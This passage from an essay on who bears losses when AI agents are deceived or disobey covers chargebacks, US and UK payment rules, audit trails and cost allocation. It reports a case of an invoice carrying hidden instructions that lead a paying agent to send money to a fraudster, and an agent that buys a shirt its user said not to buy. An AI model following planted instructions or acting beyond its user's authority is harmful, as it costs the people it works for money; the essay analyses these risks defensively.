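These rules suggest that the British shop whose chatbot invented an 80% discount probably didn't have to honour it. The customer had spent an hour trying to persuade the chatbot, the checkout had rejected the code, and hardly any shop would knowingly take 80% off an £8,000 order. A shop would find it harder to avoid honouring a 10% discount. Shops often give one, so the customer could say they believed it was genuine, and the shop would have to prove otherwise. The law thus protects deployers fairly well against absurd bargains but poorly against slightly bad ones.

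The deployer needs evidence whatever the legal position. It should keep the whole conversation, including the information the agent could see, because a record that a refund was "approved" doesn't show who lied. It also has to check for cheating promptly, since it can lose the right to cancel if it delays.

### When a deceived agent pays

A court case over a false refund takes months, but a payment company can sometimes reverse a payment in days. In a chargeback, a customer disputes a card charge and the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the seller. This protects deployers whose agents buy things by card. If chargebacks recover 60% of what the agent would otherwise lose, L falls from $200 to $80, which is enough for the fragile agent in the deployment rule's example to break even when it serves the open public.

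A deployer whose agent sells things risks chargebacks. A customer can now claim, truthfully or not, that their own agent placed an order without permission. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show a valid order, the payment company's show a valid charge, and only the company that runs the agent has the instruction not to buy.

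The payment method also matters. Panellists at a banking conference in November 2026 pointed out that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In September, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, had warned that agents might steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection or type card details directly into websites. In their report, quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks wrote that customers are "not sure whether they will be protected". A deployer can avoid part of this problem by choosing the payment method for the agent.

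US law limits how much consumers lose when someone else uses their debit card or account without permission. Under an exception, a customer who gives their card or login details to another person may have to bear the loss if that person makes payments the customer didn't intend. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for large US banks, warns that an agent's mistakes could fall under this exception. A customer might reply that the exception doesn't apply because software isn't a "person". Lawyers expect such questions to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

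Most deployers like the café are firms, and these consumer limits don't cover business bank accounts. For business transfers, US commercial law generally lets a bank make the customer bear the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. An agent with the firm's real login details will pass that procedure even when a stranger is telling it whom to pay.

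British payment rules cover some small firms. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, shows how a payment by a deceived agent can still fall outside all of them. In its example, a very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account.

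Britain offers two ways to get such money back. If the business didn't authorize the payment, its bank must normally refund it. But the business gave the agent power to pay invoices, and the law allows consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the payment was authorized. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many customers, including very small businesses, whom a fraudster tricked into authorizing a payment. But the rules define the scam as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and don't address cases where the fraudster deceives only the consumer's software.

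RUSI suggests that the answer may depend on what the business agreed to. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. If the business had given only the narrow permission, it could argue more convincingly that the payment to the fraudster was unauthorized. It would be safer still to have the payment software reject any account that isn't on the list of verified supplier accounts, because that would prevent the loss.

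### Records of what the user authorized

Several groups want better evidence of what people ask their agents to do. *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the six banks want each purchase by an agent to carry a record of the customer's request, the authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can allocate liability for agents' payments, but that there is no practical way to prove who gave an agent authority to do what.

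According to Fortune, such a system would have to connect the user's account, the particular agent and the task. It would also need limits for that task, a way to link the records of all the companies involved, a check before each action, and protection against secret changes to the records. In the shirt example, the company behind the agent would turn the request into a rule such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve it before the agent began. The shop could then see that the agent had no permission to buy.

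Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates some of these records. In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have a federal agency identify or develop standards for proving that a user authorized an agent. But Fortune points out that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase.

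Card networks are working on the related problem of recognizing agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents and are working with Ant International, a payments company, on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. If a protocol ties each agent to a vetted firm, a cheat will find it harder to come back under a new name, but the protocol won't show whether a stranger has just hijacked the agent.

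Records also protect less against deception than against disobedience. The shirt agent ignored its instructions, and a signed copy of them would prove it. The agent in RUSI's example paid an invoice, as its owner had asked, and only the bank details were false. Even a perfect record of "pay this invoice" wouldn't show that the payment was wrong, but a record that listed the permitted account would. Software could check the bank details against that account before paying.

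### Who can prevent the loss

In November 2026, Citi changed its online user agreement to make customers responsible for what their agents do (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes banks telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked. These terms protect the bank but don't make agents harder to fool.

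The deployment rule can lead to the wrong decision when someone other than the deployer bears the loss. In the earlier example, a fragile agent open to the public brings in $2 and loses $5 to manipulation per interaction. Suppose the wholesaler's software vendor agrees to pay for every successful attack. The wholesaler now gains $2 per interaction, so under the rule it should deploy the agent, but the two firms together still lose $3 per interaction.

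If the vendor can prevent 80% of the loss by spending 50 cents per interaction, the arrangement makes sense. The remaining attacks cost $1, the precautions cost 50 cents, and the two firms together gain 50 cents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

A vendor that understands the risk but can't reduce it would charge at least $5 per interaction, and the wholesaler would give up the agent. So when both firms are well informed, the wholesaler soon sees the loss in the vendor's price. The danger is greater when the loss shifts to someone who doesn't know the risk or never agreed to take it, such as a customer whose medical records an agent is tricked into giving away. Contracts between a deployer and its vendor can't take away that customer's rights, because such agreements "do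 not bind consumers or regulators" (Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by CPI).

Who can prevent a loss depends on how the agent was tricked. A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. This would put pressure on the firms that can train a model to resist planted instructions, a fix that would reach everyone at once. But no AI provider can know whether a café claiming a refund really received spoiled coffee. The wholesaler can find out by checking its deliveries, and it would have less reason to check if the provider had to pay for false refunds.

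Several parties could have helped guard against the hidden text in RUSI's invoice. The business could have limited its agent to a fixed list of accounts, the developer could have made the model more robust, and the business's bank could have questioned a first payment to an unknown account. The fraudster's bank could have noticed an account that receives money from strangers and is emptied at once. When Britain's reimbursement scheme began in 2024, it split the cost equally between the paying and receiving banks, which gave the fraudster's bank a reason to look for such accounts. If the scheme doesn't cover payments made by deceived software, the business bears the whole loss, and neither bank saves any money by stopping the next such payment.
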